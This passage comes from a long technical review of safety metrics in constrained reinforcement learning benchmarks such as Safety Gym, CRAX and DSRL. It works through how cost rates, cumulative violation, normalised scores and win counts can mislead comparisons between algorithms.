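CPO and WCSAC incurred the same cost per training step, but by the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a full-length episode. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. After training, however, WCSAC's policy hardly ever incurs a cost, while CPO's exceeds the cost limit.

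TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC at every stage, although its final policy exceeds the budget by the widest margin of the three. It learned to drive straight through the forbidden region to the centre, which takes about nine steps out of 50, a ratio of 0.18. A policy can therefore get a good EMCC by violating the constraint briefly in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and advise reading EMCC together with the episode cost curve.

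A harder problem is that the methods' rollouts differ in size. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout, while the SAC-based methods collected one. Each rollout's score is the maximum over its episodes, so a method with larger rollouts can get a worse score for the same behaviour. Suppose one episode in 100 contains an unsafe run lasting half its length and the others contain none. Averaging the highest tenth of rollout scores gives 0.05 with one episode per rollout and about 0.48 with ten.

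This strengthens the comparison between CPO and WCSAC, since CPO scored better despite its larger rollouts, but it weakens another of the paper's examples. On the Safety-Gymnasium task PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost per training step of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third (0.21 against 0.58). Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that SAC-Lagrangian explored less dangerously. But TRPO-Lagrangian's score was the maximum over 20 episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's came from one, so rollout size could explain some or all of the gap. Using the same number of episodes per rollout for every method would remove the problem.

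Whether a long violation is worse than several short ones also depends on the danger. Twenty steps in a row on a hot surface harm a motor more than 20 steps with time to cool in between. If the cost marks a collision with a person, 20 separate contacts may mean 20 separate accidents, yet EMCC would give the robot that caused them a lower score than a robot that made one long contact. For that kind of danger, the number of times the robot enters the unsafe state is more informative than the length of its longest stay.

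### How severe each event is

According to the source code of ALF, a reinforcement-learning library that loads the original Safety Gym suite, a step in that suite costs 1 if any of its component costs is positive, so touching two dangerous objects at once costs the same as touching one. Tetteh and Fleming describe the cost in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks as a sum of the separate violations, so the same step could cost 2 there. Neither rule accounts for how deep the robot went into a hazard or how hard it hit an object.

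A graded cost does. For a speed v and a limit v_max, the two kinds of cost are

$$c^{\text{binary}}=\mathbf{1}[v>v_{\max}],\qquad c^{\text{graded}}=\max(0,\;v-v_{\max}).$$

Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second. One robot drives at 2.1 for ten steps, and another drives at 6 for two steps. The binary cost, which counts the steps over the limit, is 10 for the slower robot and 2 for the faster one. The graded cost, which adds up the excess speed at each step, is 1 for the slower robot and 8 for the faster one, so the ranking reverses. Penetration depth works the same way, with the robot's distance from the edge of the hazard in place of the excess speed.

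Tomilin and colleagues use both binary and graded costs in CRAX. The cost is binary for breaking a speed limit, leaving the permitted area, touching the ground with a restricted limb or hitting a solid obstacle. The cost of entering a hazard region can grow with depth, and the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the excess. A cost of 25 therefore means 25 unsafe steps on some of these tasks, while on others it also depends on how severe each violation is. The evaluation nevertheless uses the same safety threshold of 25 for every task.

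Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends binary costs because a designer only has to specify which event counts, and the budget is then a number of unsafe steps. With the graded speed cost, a budget of 25 allows 250 steps at 0.1 metres per second over the limit, or five steps at 5 metres per second over it. The designer has to decide whether those are equally bad. If harm rises with the square of the excess speed, the five faster steps are worse.

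Some designs use two distance thresholds to separate near misses from collisions. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and a collision at a shorter distance ends the episode. The robot can therefore learn from near misses before it hits anything. But a crash stops the cost from accumulating, so unless the collision itself carries a large cost, a robot that crashes early can have a lower episode cost than one that stays close to obstacles for the whole run but never hits them. Counting collisions separately would show which robot crashed.

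Changing the cost function also changes what the algorithm learns. *AutoCost* (2023) replaced the binary cost with one that penalizes every movement towards the nearest hazard, even when the robot is outside it. CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward fell. Several other hand-designed costs also failed to achieve both zero violations and satisfactory reward, and a cost that works well for one algorithm can make another perform worse. This is a reason for caution about training on graded costs, but not about using them for evaluation. A researcher can train on a binary cost and still record how far the robot enters a hazard, its excess speed or its impact force when testing the finished policy.

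### The constraint that the algorithms were asked to meet

A fair objection is that most of these algorithms were designed to constrain expected cost, and policy B, with a mean of 15, satisfies that constraint. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty according to the mean treats policies with the same mean identically. It would relax the penalty for B exactly as it would for C.

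Some papers are clear about this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as a limit on expected accumulated cost and notes that this does not guarantee that every episode stays within budget. The paper also proves a guarantee that holds "with high probability" over the randomness of learning. That guarantee still covers only the expected cost, so it does not imply that nearly every episode is safe.

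The objection is a good defence of an algorithm that met its constraint, but not of the results in the eight rows of Tetteh and Fleming's main table that missed it. It also doesn't justify calling policy B safe without saying in what sense. Ray and colleagues mention the alternative limits described earlier as possible extensions, so using expected cost in a benchmark is a choice, and an evaluator can add other measures. Adding the CVaR requires no new simulation, because it can be computed from the same 100 episode costs as the mean.

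The objection carries more weight when a ranking uses a measure the algorithms were not trained for. SAC-Lagrangian looks poor on tail cost when trained to a mean cost of 25, but Tetteh and Fleming made it tail-safe on two locomotion tasks by lowering the target. The reverse mismatch can also occur. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops methods for a per-step limit, so to use Safety-Gymnasium it has to convert the benchmark's episode budget d into a threshold of d(1 − γ) per step, which is 0.25 for d = 25 and γ = 0.99. It treats the results as a test of how far its methods extend to a kind of constraint they were not designed for.

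Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, change the assignment itself. Their method checks the distribution of recent episode costs before each policy update. It rescales each cost C to the smaller of C/d and 1, so that 0 means a clean episode and 1 means an episode that reached or exceeded the budget. It then compares the results with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable:

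$$U=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h]+\lambda\Big[(a_0^{*}-a_0)_+ + (a_1-a_1^{*})_+ + w\,S\Big].$$

In this formula, a₀ is the share of clean episodes, a₁ is the share at or over budget, and w is the share in between. The starred values are the reference shares, and the subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. S uses the kernelized Stein discrepancy to measure how far the in-between costs depart from the reference. The function h assigns a risk to each rescaled cost, and λ sets how heavily departures count. If U is below a chosen threshold, the next update optimizes for reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

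Chemingui and colleagues built this check on top of CPO and trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds. They report the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training, which they call tail feasibility, and the average return of those episodes. EVO, one of their comparison methods, fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs.

| PointGoal1 | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes |
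|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3% | 14.3 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |

SteinGate gets about half of CPO's return, but far fewer of its episodes go over budget. Its return is more than twice EVO's at almost the same level of safety. Results are similar on the corresponding task with the Car robot.

Chemingui and colleagues say that SteinGate reduces both the frequency and the severity of violations, but tail feasibility measures only frequency. The method also ignores the size of an overrun, because a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 both become 1. They argue that the size matters less than exceeding the limit at all, which is reasonable for a motor that fails at a fixed temperature but not for damage that keeps growing. The rescaling also makes B look safer than C, since B goes over budget in 10% of episodes and C in 50%, whereas CVaR at 10% ranks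 C as safer.

The published percentages are not enough to tell whether SteinGate is tail-safe in Tetteh and Fleming's sense, because they don't include how far episodes went over budget. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of its episodes did so. If those episodes had an average cost of 50 and all the others had zero cost, the CVaR at 10% would be 6.5, but if they averaged 500, it would be 65.

Even so, the result is in tension with Tetteh and Fleming's finding that tighter constraints on PointGoal1 destroy the return before they control the tail. SteinGate kept a useful return while nearly all its episodes stayed within budget. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because SteinGate trained for ten times as many steps and its figures come from training episodes, not from a separate test of the finished policy. Running SteinGate's final policies for 100 fresh episodes and averaging the costs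 of the ten highest-cost episodes would show whether no method can control the tail on PointGoal1, or whether the earlier methods needed more training or a different kind of constraint.

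## How is safety during training measured?

An agent that learns by trial and error usually does some unsafe things before it learns to avoid them. Scores for the finished policy leave this period out, so two training runs can get the same safety score even if one involved much more unsafe behaviour. Researchers use separate scores for the training run, and these can disagree with each other.

### When harm during training matters

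If all training takes place in a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time. The designer can discard every policy except the last, so only the final policy's behaviour matters for safety. On hardware, mistakes during training have physical consequences. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a four-legged robot that is learning to run as fast as possible, falls, and is too badly damaged to try again.

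Ray and colleagues expected more training to move from simulators to the real world, especially for tasks involving people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate. Current benchmarks are still far from that setting. Tomilin and colleagues trained each CRAX policy for 500 million steps. For their Humanoid robot, which acts every 0.015 seconds, that would be 87 days of continuous movement. Nobody would train a physical robot that way, so the training cost in such a benchmark is useful for comparing algorithms but not for predicting how often a real robot would fall.

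Zero harm during training is often impossible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed. Ray and colleagues add that methods with neither a model of the environment nor a replay buffer (a store of past experience) have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to limit the probability of failure at every stage of training. They train a second network, the safety critic, to overestimate the risk of each action, and the agent avoids actions whose estimated risk is too high. They prove a bound on each updated policy's chance of failure that holds with high probability, but it contains the same loose term as the CPO bound. In five simulated domains, they report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods.

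Even a perfectly enforced limit on each policy's failure rate would not cap the total number of failures during training. If every policy fails in at most 5% of episodes, 10,000 training episodes could still include about 500 failures. The total matters more than the rate for a robot that breaks when it falls.

### Cost rate

Early papers on constrained learning often compared plots of cost during training by eye, and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted every entry into an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting and proposed the cost rate:

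$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of environment steps}}.$$

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated over training divided by the total number of environment steps. The paper chooses this metric on the grounds that it corresponds directly to safety outcomes and allows comparison of runs of different lengths. Multiplying the cost rate by the episode length gives the average episode cost during training. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the average episode cost is within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

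They admit two weaknesses. The first is that a much longer run can "average away" harm done early on. Suppose a robot incurs a total cost of 100,000 in its first million steps and then 0.01 per step. Its cost rate is 0.1 after one million steps. After ten million, it is

$$\frac{100{,}000+9{,}000{,}000\times 0.01}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.019.$$

The average cost rate fell by four fifths, although the total cost nearly doubled, from 100,000 to 190,000. For its first million steps, the run was at four times the budget. Its average cost rate reached the budget of 0.025 after six million steps, and the run counted as within budget from then on simply because the researcher kept it going.

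Ray and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing two agents' cost rates only after equal numbers of steps. But they trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so the problem remains in comparisons across robots. The same burst of early cost would add ten times as much to Point's cost rate as to Doggo's.

The second weakness is that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. An agent that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one with a cost of 25 in every episode. Ray and colleagues consider the swinging run clearly less desirable because it is unstable.

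### All cost or only the excess?

Other measures count only cost above the budget. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues define the cumulative violation of a training run as

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where Ĉ(t) is the mean episode cost after t environment steps, and the run lasts from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0 means that the mean cost never exceeded the budget, and a value of 1 means that the overshoot averaged a full budget, or 25 per episode.

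The table shows both measures for four invented runs of ten million steps, with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25. The first run is from the example above. The alternating run switches between its two cost levels every 20,000 steps.

| Mean episode cost during training | Total cost | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the first million steps, then 10 | 190,000 | 0.019 | 0.30 |
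| 25 throughout | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 26 throughout | 260,000 | 0.026 | 0.04 |
| Alternating between 0 and 50 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0.50 |

The first run has the best cost rate but the second-worst cumulative violation. Cumulative violation also distinguishes the alternating run from the steady one at 25, which the cost rate cannot do, but only because the swings are slow enough to show up in the batch means. If the alternating run had switched after every episode, each batch would have averaged 25 and the run's cumulative violation would have been 0.

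The formula counts only the excess, but it also divides by the length of the run, so early harm still counts for less in a longer run. The first run's cumulative violation was 3 after one million steps, ten times its final value. Tomilin and colleagues train every method for the same number of steps, so the division does not distort their comparison.

Ray and colleagues argue for counting all cost because equal sums of cost typically carry equal safety risk. A run with a constant episode cost of 25 includes five times as many unsafe steps as a run with a constant cost of 5, yet both have a cumulative violation of 0. If the cost counts falls or collisions, ignoring that difference is hard to justify.

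But their own argument for budgets is that safety requirements have a saturation point. If the budget marks that point, as it might for a motor that cools between episodes, cost below it is harmless and only the excess should count. The usual budget of 25 seldom has such a justification, which favours counting all cost, at least in the navigation tasks. Reporting both the total cost and the total excess, neither divided by run length, would avoid most of the problem, and both can be computed from the same log.

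The choice also affects how large an improvement looks. Across the 18 Safety Gym tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies had on average 2.6% of the excess cost of ordinary PPO, but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of PPO's. A policy that stays exactly at the budget throughout training has no excess cost but still has a cost rate of 0.025, so the gap does not show that PPO-Lagrangian was especially dangerous early on.

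### Fast learning and overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared cumulative violation for four methods on Level 1, the easiest level of their eight tasks. Besides FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, they tested a PID Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty weight with a standard control technique to reduce overshoot, and P3O, which raises its penalty on cost whenever the constraint is violated. They also measured learning speed as the area under each method's reward curve relative to the best final reward on that task.

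P3O had the highest average learning score (0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID method) and learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks. Tomilin and colleagues report that P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. This claim can be strictly true of only five tasks, because no method exceeded the budget on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway. Even PPO, which ignores cost, ended within budget on those two, so the constraint had little effect there.

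FOCOPS learned fastest on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach but had a lower cumulative violation than P3O on all three, so the fastest learning did not always require the most violation.

Final scores leave out violations during training, most clearly in Humanoid Velocity, where the robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the budget at the end, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training.

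| Humanoid Velocity, Level 1 | Final return | Final episode cost | Over budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PID Lagrangian | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | no |

P3O's overshoot on this task averaged more than the full budget per episode. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes and a total excess cost of more than 6 million. The final episode cost of 19.3 does not reflect this excess. FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout, but it barely learned to move forward, so this is weak evidence of safe exploration.

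The two Lagrangian methods ended with similar returns and costs on this task, but the PID version had a lower cumulative violation on every task where either method exceeded the budget. The PID version was designed to achieve this improvement, which a table of final scores would largely omit.

### How often violations occur and how long they last

Cumulative violation combines the size and duration of every overshoot in one number. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes three measures that describe violations separately. Its method, also called CSPO, is Lagrangian and adds a correction only while cost is over budget. The correction is smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting.

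These measures use training epochs of 20,000 steps each. An epoch is unsafe if its mean episode cost, C_k, exceeds the budget.

- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs that are unsafe, leaving out the first 30% of training.
- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the mean cost is back within budget.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. A value of 1 means that recovery cost the agent no reward.

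Each run has 500 epochs, so violation frequency ignores the first 150, or three million steps. That makes sense for judging how steadily a method stays within the budget once it has learned something. But Belouadah and colleagues also describe it as a measure of how often violations occur "throughout training", even though it leaves out the period when an untrained agent is likely to be most dangerous. The first invented run, which spent its first million steps at four times the budget, has a violation frequency of 0%.

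Violation frequency also does not account for the size of a violation. The run with a constant mean cost of 26 has a violation frequency of 100%, while the one that alternates between 0 and 50 has 50%. If a policy's true mean cost is exactly at the budget of 25, the average over an epoch's 20 or so episodes will often exceed 25 by chance. A method that uses its whole budget can therefore look much less safe than one that settles slightly below it.

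Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian method, and CUP projects each updated policy back towards the safe set. These are some of the results:

| Task | Method | Violations | Time to safety (epochs) | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CSPO | 66.4 | 3.1 | 1.00 |
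| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 111.6 | 7.1 | 1.00 |
| PointGoal | FOCOPS | 214.5 | 21.5 | 0.99 |
| PointButton | CSPO | 104.0 | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| PointButton | PPO-Lagrangian | 82.6 | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 101.0 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | APPO | 135.4 | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | CUP | 36.0 | 6.3 | 1.06 |

The violations counted must be unsafe epochs, not separate violations, because 214.5 separate violations lasting 21.5 epochs each would not fit in a 500-epoch run.

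CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks. APPO was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to its design, which makes it more cautious where cost is sensitive to the policy. On Humanoid, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover in the most sensitive conditions and 2.3 in the least sensitive, which fits that explanation.

Algorithms that recover faster do not always have fewer violations. On PointButton, PPO-Lagrangian had fewer unsafe epochs than CSPO but took longer to recover. On Humanoid, CUP had by far the fewest unsafe epochs, although it recovered more slowly than CSPO or APPO. On PointGoal, CSPO did better than PPO-Lagrangian on both measures even though its final mean cost was closer to the budget (23.7, against 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian), which is good evidence that CSPO's cost was steadier there.

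Time to safety is undefined for a violation that continues until training ends, so an average over completed recoveries would leave out the worst cases. For example, the run with a constant mean cost of 26 would have no time to safety.

Reward preservation barely distinguishes the methods on PointGoal, where all six scored between 0.98 and 1.00. It is also unreliable when returns are close to zero or negative. If the return was negative both before and after a recovery, a ratio below 1 means that the return improved. On CarButton, the PID Lagrangian method had a reward preservation of 0.83, but its average return at the end of training was −1.36, so the ratio may not indicate a 17% loss.

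### Exploratory actions and test episodes

A plot of cost against training steps can come from training episodes or from periodic test episodes. In training episodes, the agent explores by sampling each action from a range of possibilities to find out which ones work. Test episodes interrupt training to try out the current policy, often with its average action instead of a sampled one.

Suppose the average action takes the Point robot past a hazard with 5 centimetres to spare, and sampling regularly pushes it 10 centimetres off course. The robot enters the hazard during training, when its actions are sampled, but not in tests that use the average action. A cumulative violation calculated from the test episodes could therefore be 0 for a robot that spent much of its training in hazards.

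Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring safety over all of the agent's experience, not just in separate tests. On a physical robot, that should include the tests too. If a researcher runs ten 1,000-step test episodes after every 100,000 training steps, the tests add 10% to the robot's operating time, and a collision during a test can do the same damage as one during training.

CRAX is unclear about whether its safety figures come from training or test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation using the "evaluated" episode cost, which suggests test episodes, but they state elsewhere that the reported costs come from training episodes. If they used test episodes, the figures for P3O and the other methods exclude violations during exploration.

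Training can look safer than testing, even though the agent explores during training. In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent samples a new action whenever the safety critic rejects one, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the least risky one it found. The critic therefore works as a safety filter during training, and the same policy could fail more often when tested without it.

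*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* proposes separate metrics for training and testing because each set reveals details the other misses. For training on hardware, the training metrics should include the total cost of the actions the robot actually executed, counted from the first step.

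## What happens when safety scores are averaged over seeds and tasks?

Most benchmark results combine scores from several policies. Researchers train each algorithm several times on each task, using a different random seed for each run, then average the scores over seeds and often over tasks. In a plain average of costs, safe results can offset unsafe ones.

### Safe seeds and unsafe seeds

Suppose an algorithm produces three policies for a task with a cost budget of 25, and their mean episode costs are 5, 5 and 60. The average is 23.3, so the algorithm would look safe in a table of averages, although one of its three policies exceeds twice the budget. A second algorithm with costs of 23, 23 and 24 has the same average, and all three of its policies are within budget.

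The CMDP constraint applies to each policy separately, and a robot runs only one, so the first algorithm's average cost of 23.3 is a poor guide to deployment. Going by these three seeds, someone who trains the algorithm once and deploys the result has a one-in-three chance of getting the policy with a cost of 60. Someone who can test all three policies first will choose one with a cost of 5.

The algorithms differ on two other scores. The share of runs within budget is two thirds for the first algorithm and 100% for the second. The average excess over budget, which counts every run within budget as zero, is 11.7 (35 divided by 3) for the first algorithm and zero for the second.

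### Safety Gym's normalised scores

Averaging over tasks raises a further problem, because tasks differ in scale. An untrained eye cannot tell whether a return of 10 is good on one task and poor on another, and the task with the largest numbers would dominate a plain average. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each score by the score of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, in the same environment E:

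$$
\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}},\qquad
\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{E}-d)},\qquad
\bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}.
$$

J_r and J_c are the mean return and mean episode cost at the end of a training run, and ρ_c is the cost rate over the whole of training. The superscript E marks PPO's value, and ε is one millionth. A normalised violation of 0.5 means the run went over budget by half as much as PPO did.

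The numerator of the violation score is clipped at zero, so an average score of zero means that every run on every task met its budget. If PPO has a cost of 75, the denominator is 50, and the three policies with costs of 5, 5 and 60 score 0, 0 and 0.7, for an average of 0.23. Without clipping, they would score −0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and the average of −0.03 would make the algorithm appear to be within budget.

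The clipping happens once per run, after averaging over episodes, so low-cost episodes can still offset high-cost ones within a run. Policy B from the earlier example has a normalised violation of zero because its mean cost is 15, even though a tenth of its episodes have a cost of 150.

These are the averages that Ray and colleagues published in 2019, over 18 tasks with three seeds each:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
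|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO achieved most of PPO's return but still had more than half of its excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost, but their returns were a quarter to a third of PPO's.

The averages conceal large differences between robots. CPO's violation was 0.353 on the Point tasks and 0.361 on the Car tasks, but 1.065 on the tasks with the four-legged Doggo, slightly worse than that of an algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.348 with Point, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo, where it learned nothing useful. A reader who saw only its average return of 0.24 could think it was mediocre with all three robots.

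The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks, four of which use the Point robot. TRPO-Lagrangian's return rises from 0.331 on all 18 tasks to 0.565 on those six, and CPO's rises from 0.784 to 1.021.

Dividing by PPO's excess also makes the same violation count for less on more dangerous tasks. Going over budget by 40 scores 0.8 if PPO has a cost of 75, but only 0.2 if PPO has a cost of 225. CPO's average violation was 0.757 on the easier level of Safety Gym and 0.428 on the harder one, where unsafe objects are denser. This drop doesn't show that CPO entered fewer hazards on the harder level, because PPO's cost was much higher there. Ray and colleagues' plots of the raw cost for every task are better evidence on this point.

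The formula inflates scores when PPO itself stays within the budget. If PPO has a cost of 24 under a budget of 25, the difference is negative and the denominator becomes ε, or one millionth. A run with a cost of 26, which is over budget by 1, then scores one million. Averaged with zeros from 17 other tasks, that score would still give the algorithm a violation of about 56,000. Even if PPO were slightly over budget, with a cost of 25.1, the same run would score 10.

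No violation average in the 2019 results is above 1.6, so the problem did not arise there, but it could easily arise in newer suites. In CRAX, PPO stays within budget on three of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, where the budgets are too loose to constrain it. Tomilin and colleagues divide the excess by the budget when they measure violations during training, which avoids the problem. A cost of 26 against a budget of 25 then scores 0.04, regardless of PPO's cost.

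### An average over budgets

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use the budget as the yardstick. Their suite, DSRL, is for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes instead of acting in the environment. It has 38 tasks, of which 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from a driving simulator called MetaDrive. For a policy with mean episode cost C, the normalised cost is

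$$
C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C+\varepsilon}{d+\varepsilon},
$$

where ε is there to prevent division by zero when the budget is zero. A value below 1 counts as safe.

Each published value is an average over 20 evaluation episodes, three seeds and three budgets. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 on the others. Liu and colleagues vary the budget to test whether an algorithm can adapt to different safety requirements. But they average the three ratios without clipping them, so passing easily at the loosest budget can offset failing at the strictest.

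Consider an algorithm that ignores the budget and always produces a policy with a cost of 34. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, its score is

$$
\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{34}{20}+\frac{34}{40}+\frac{34}{80}\right)\approx 0.99.
$$

It counts as safe, although it is 70% over the strictest budget and has not adapted at all.

BC-All, one of the methods in DSRL, comes close to this example. It imitates all the recorded episodes, safe or not, and its training does not use the budget, so its policies should have the same cost at all three budgets, apart from random variation. Its normalised cost on PointGoal1 is 0.95, which counts as safe. That corresponds to a cost of about 33 per episode, which meets the budgets of 40 and 80 but exceeds the budget of 20 by more than 60%.

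Averaging over a whole suite can also hide violations on individual tasks. BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that stayed within the cost limit, has an average cost of 0.75 over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Liu and colleagues write that it stays below the limit on all tasks, but their results show a cost above the limit of 1 on four of these 21, with 3.38 on the worst. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which predicts actions from a sequence of past states and target scores, averages 1.06, only slightly above the limit. It exceeds the limit on 12 of the 21 tasks, but values close to zero on tasks such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d bring the average down.

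Clipping would help here, as it does in Safety Gym. For the policy whose cost is always 34, the clipped excesses are 0.7, 0 and 0 as fractions of each budget, which average 0.23. Reporting the results for each budget separately would be even simpler.

### Counting safe tasks and wins

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on CRAX, with ten seeds for each of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. They summarise the results by counting the combinations on which each method is safe and those on which it wins. A method is safe on a combination if its cost, averaged over the ten seeds, is below 25. It wins if it also has the highest average return of the safe methods. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when its estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't.

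| Method | Safe combinations, out of 24 | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 (96%) | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 19 (79%) | 1 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 6 (25%) | 1 |
| PPO | 3 (12%) | 2 |

The percentages count a combination as safe based on its average cost over seeds, so PPO-Lagrangian's 96% does not mean that 96% of its policies were safe, let alone 96% of its episodes. A combination would count as safe even if its ten policies had costs of 5 and 60 in the same proportions as in the earlier example.

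Unlike a plain average, counting stops a very low cost on one task from offsetting a high cost on another. But it ignores how far a method exceeded the budget, because each failure lowers the percentage by the same amount. P3O's seven failures all had average costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPO's 21 failures ranged from 36.7 to about 1,245. P3O's 71% therefore describes a method that stays near the budget and sometimes slightly exceeds it.

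PPO-Lagrangian's two wins have the opposite explanation. On Point Goal at Level 2, it had a return of 16.7 and a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. Both were safe, but PPO-Lagrangian left most of its cost budget unused and had less than a quarter of FOCOPS's return. Whether P3O or PPO-Lagrangian did better overall depends on how much an overshoot of a few steps matters, which can't be determined from either column of the table.

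Counting wins can also mislead. PPO ignores cost but has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian, because its cost stayed within the budget anyway on the tasks it won. On Reacher Reach at Level 3, CRPO had a return of 140.0 and a cost that rounds to 25.0. Tomilin and colleagues count that as unsafe, so the win went to FOCOPS, with a return of 125.4 and a cost of 24.2. On Spider Lift at Level 3, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. No method learned to do this safely, but P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other safe method scored 0.0. PPO scored 15.6 by breaking the rule.

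### Ranking reward against safety

CRAX's wins depend on ranking every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, a rule that Ray and colleagues state explicitly. Between two safe agents with equal amounts of training, the better one has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. For whole algorithms, Ray and colleagues require an average violation of zero, or "within noise of zero", before they compare return and cost rate.

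In Ray and colleagues' 2019 results, CPO fails the first test, with a violation of 0.593. The two Lagrangian methods pass if violations of 0.018 and 0.026 count as noise, but they don't define what counts as noise. If both methods pass, neither beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

This rule can reward an agent for doing nothing. A Point robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves has a cost of zero and a return of about zero, and it ranks above a robot that reaches goal after goal with a mean cost of 26. Something similar happens in real results. On the MetaDrive tasks, an offline method called CPQ had an average normalised cost of 0.06 and return of −0.06. Liu and colleagues set zero at the lowest return observed on a task, so CPQ did slightly worse than that on average. It still counts as safe and ranks above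 BCQ-Lag, which had a return of 0.54 and a cost of 2.05.

The rule follows from the CMDP constraint. If the budget marks a real limit, such as the heat that destroys a motor, exceeding it makes a robot unusable, which is worse than leaving it idle. Liu and colleagues defend a similar order for offline learning, putting compliance with the safety rules before reward, but they also warn against agents that are too conservative.

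An idle agent also ranks last among the safe agents, so it can rank first overall only if no other safe agent does better. CDT, with a return of 0.42 and a cost of 0.80 on the MetaDrive tasks, ranks above CPQ and BCQ-Lag.

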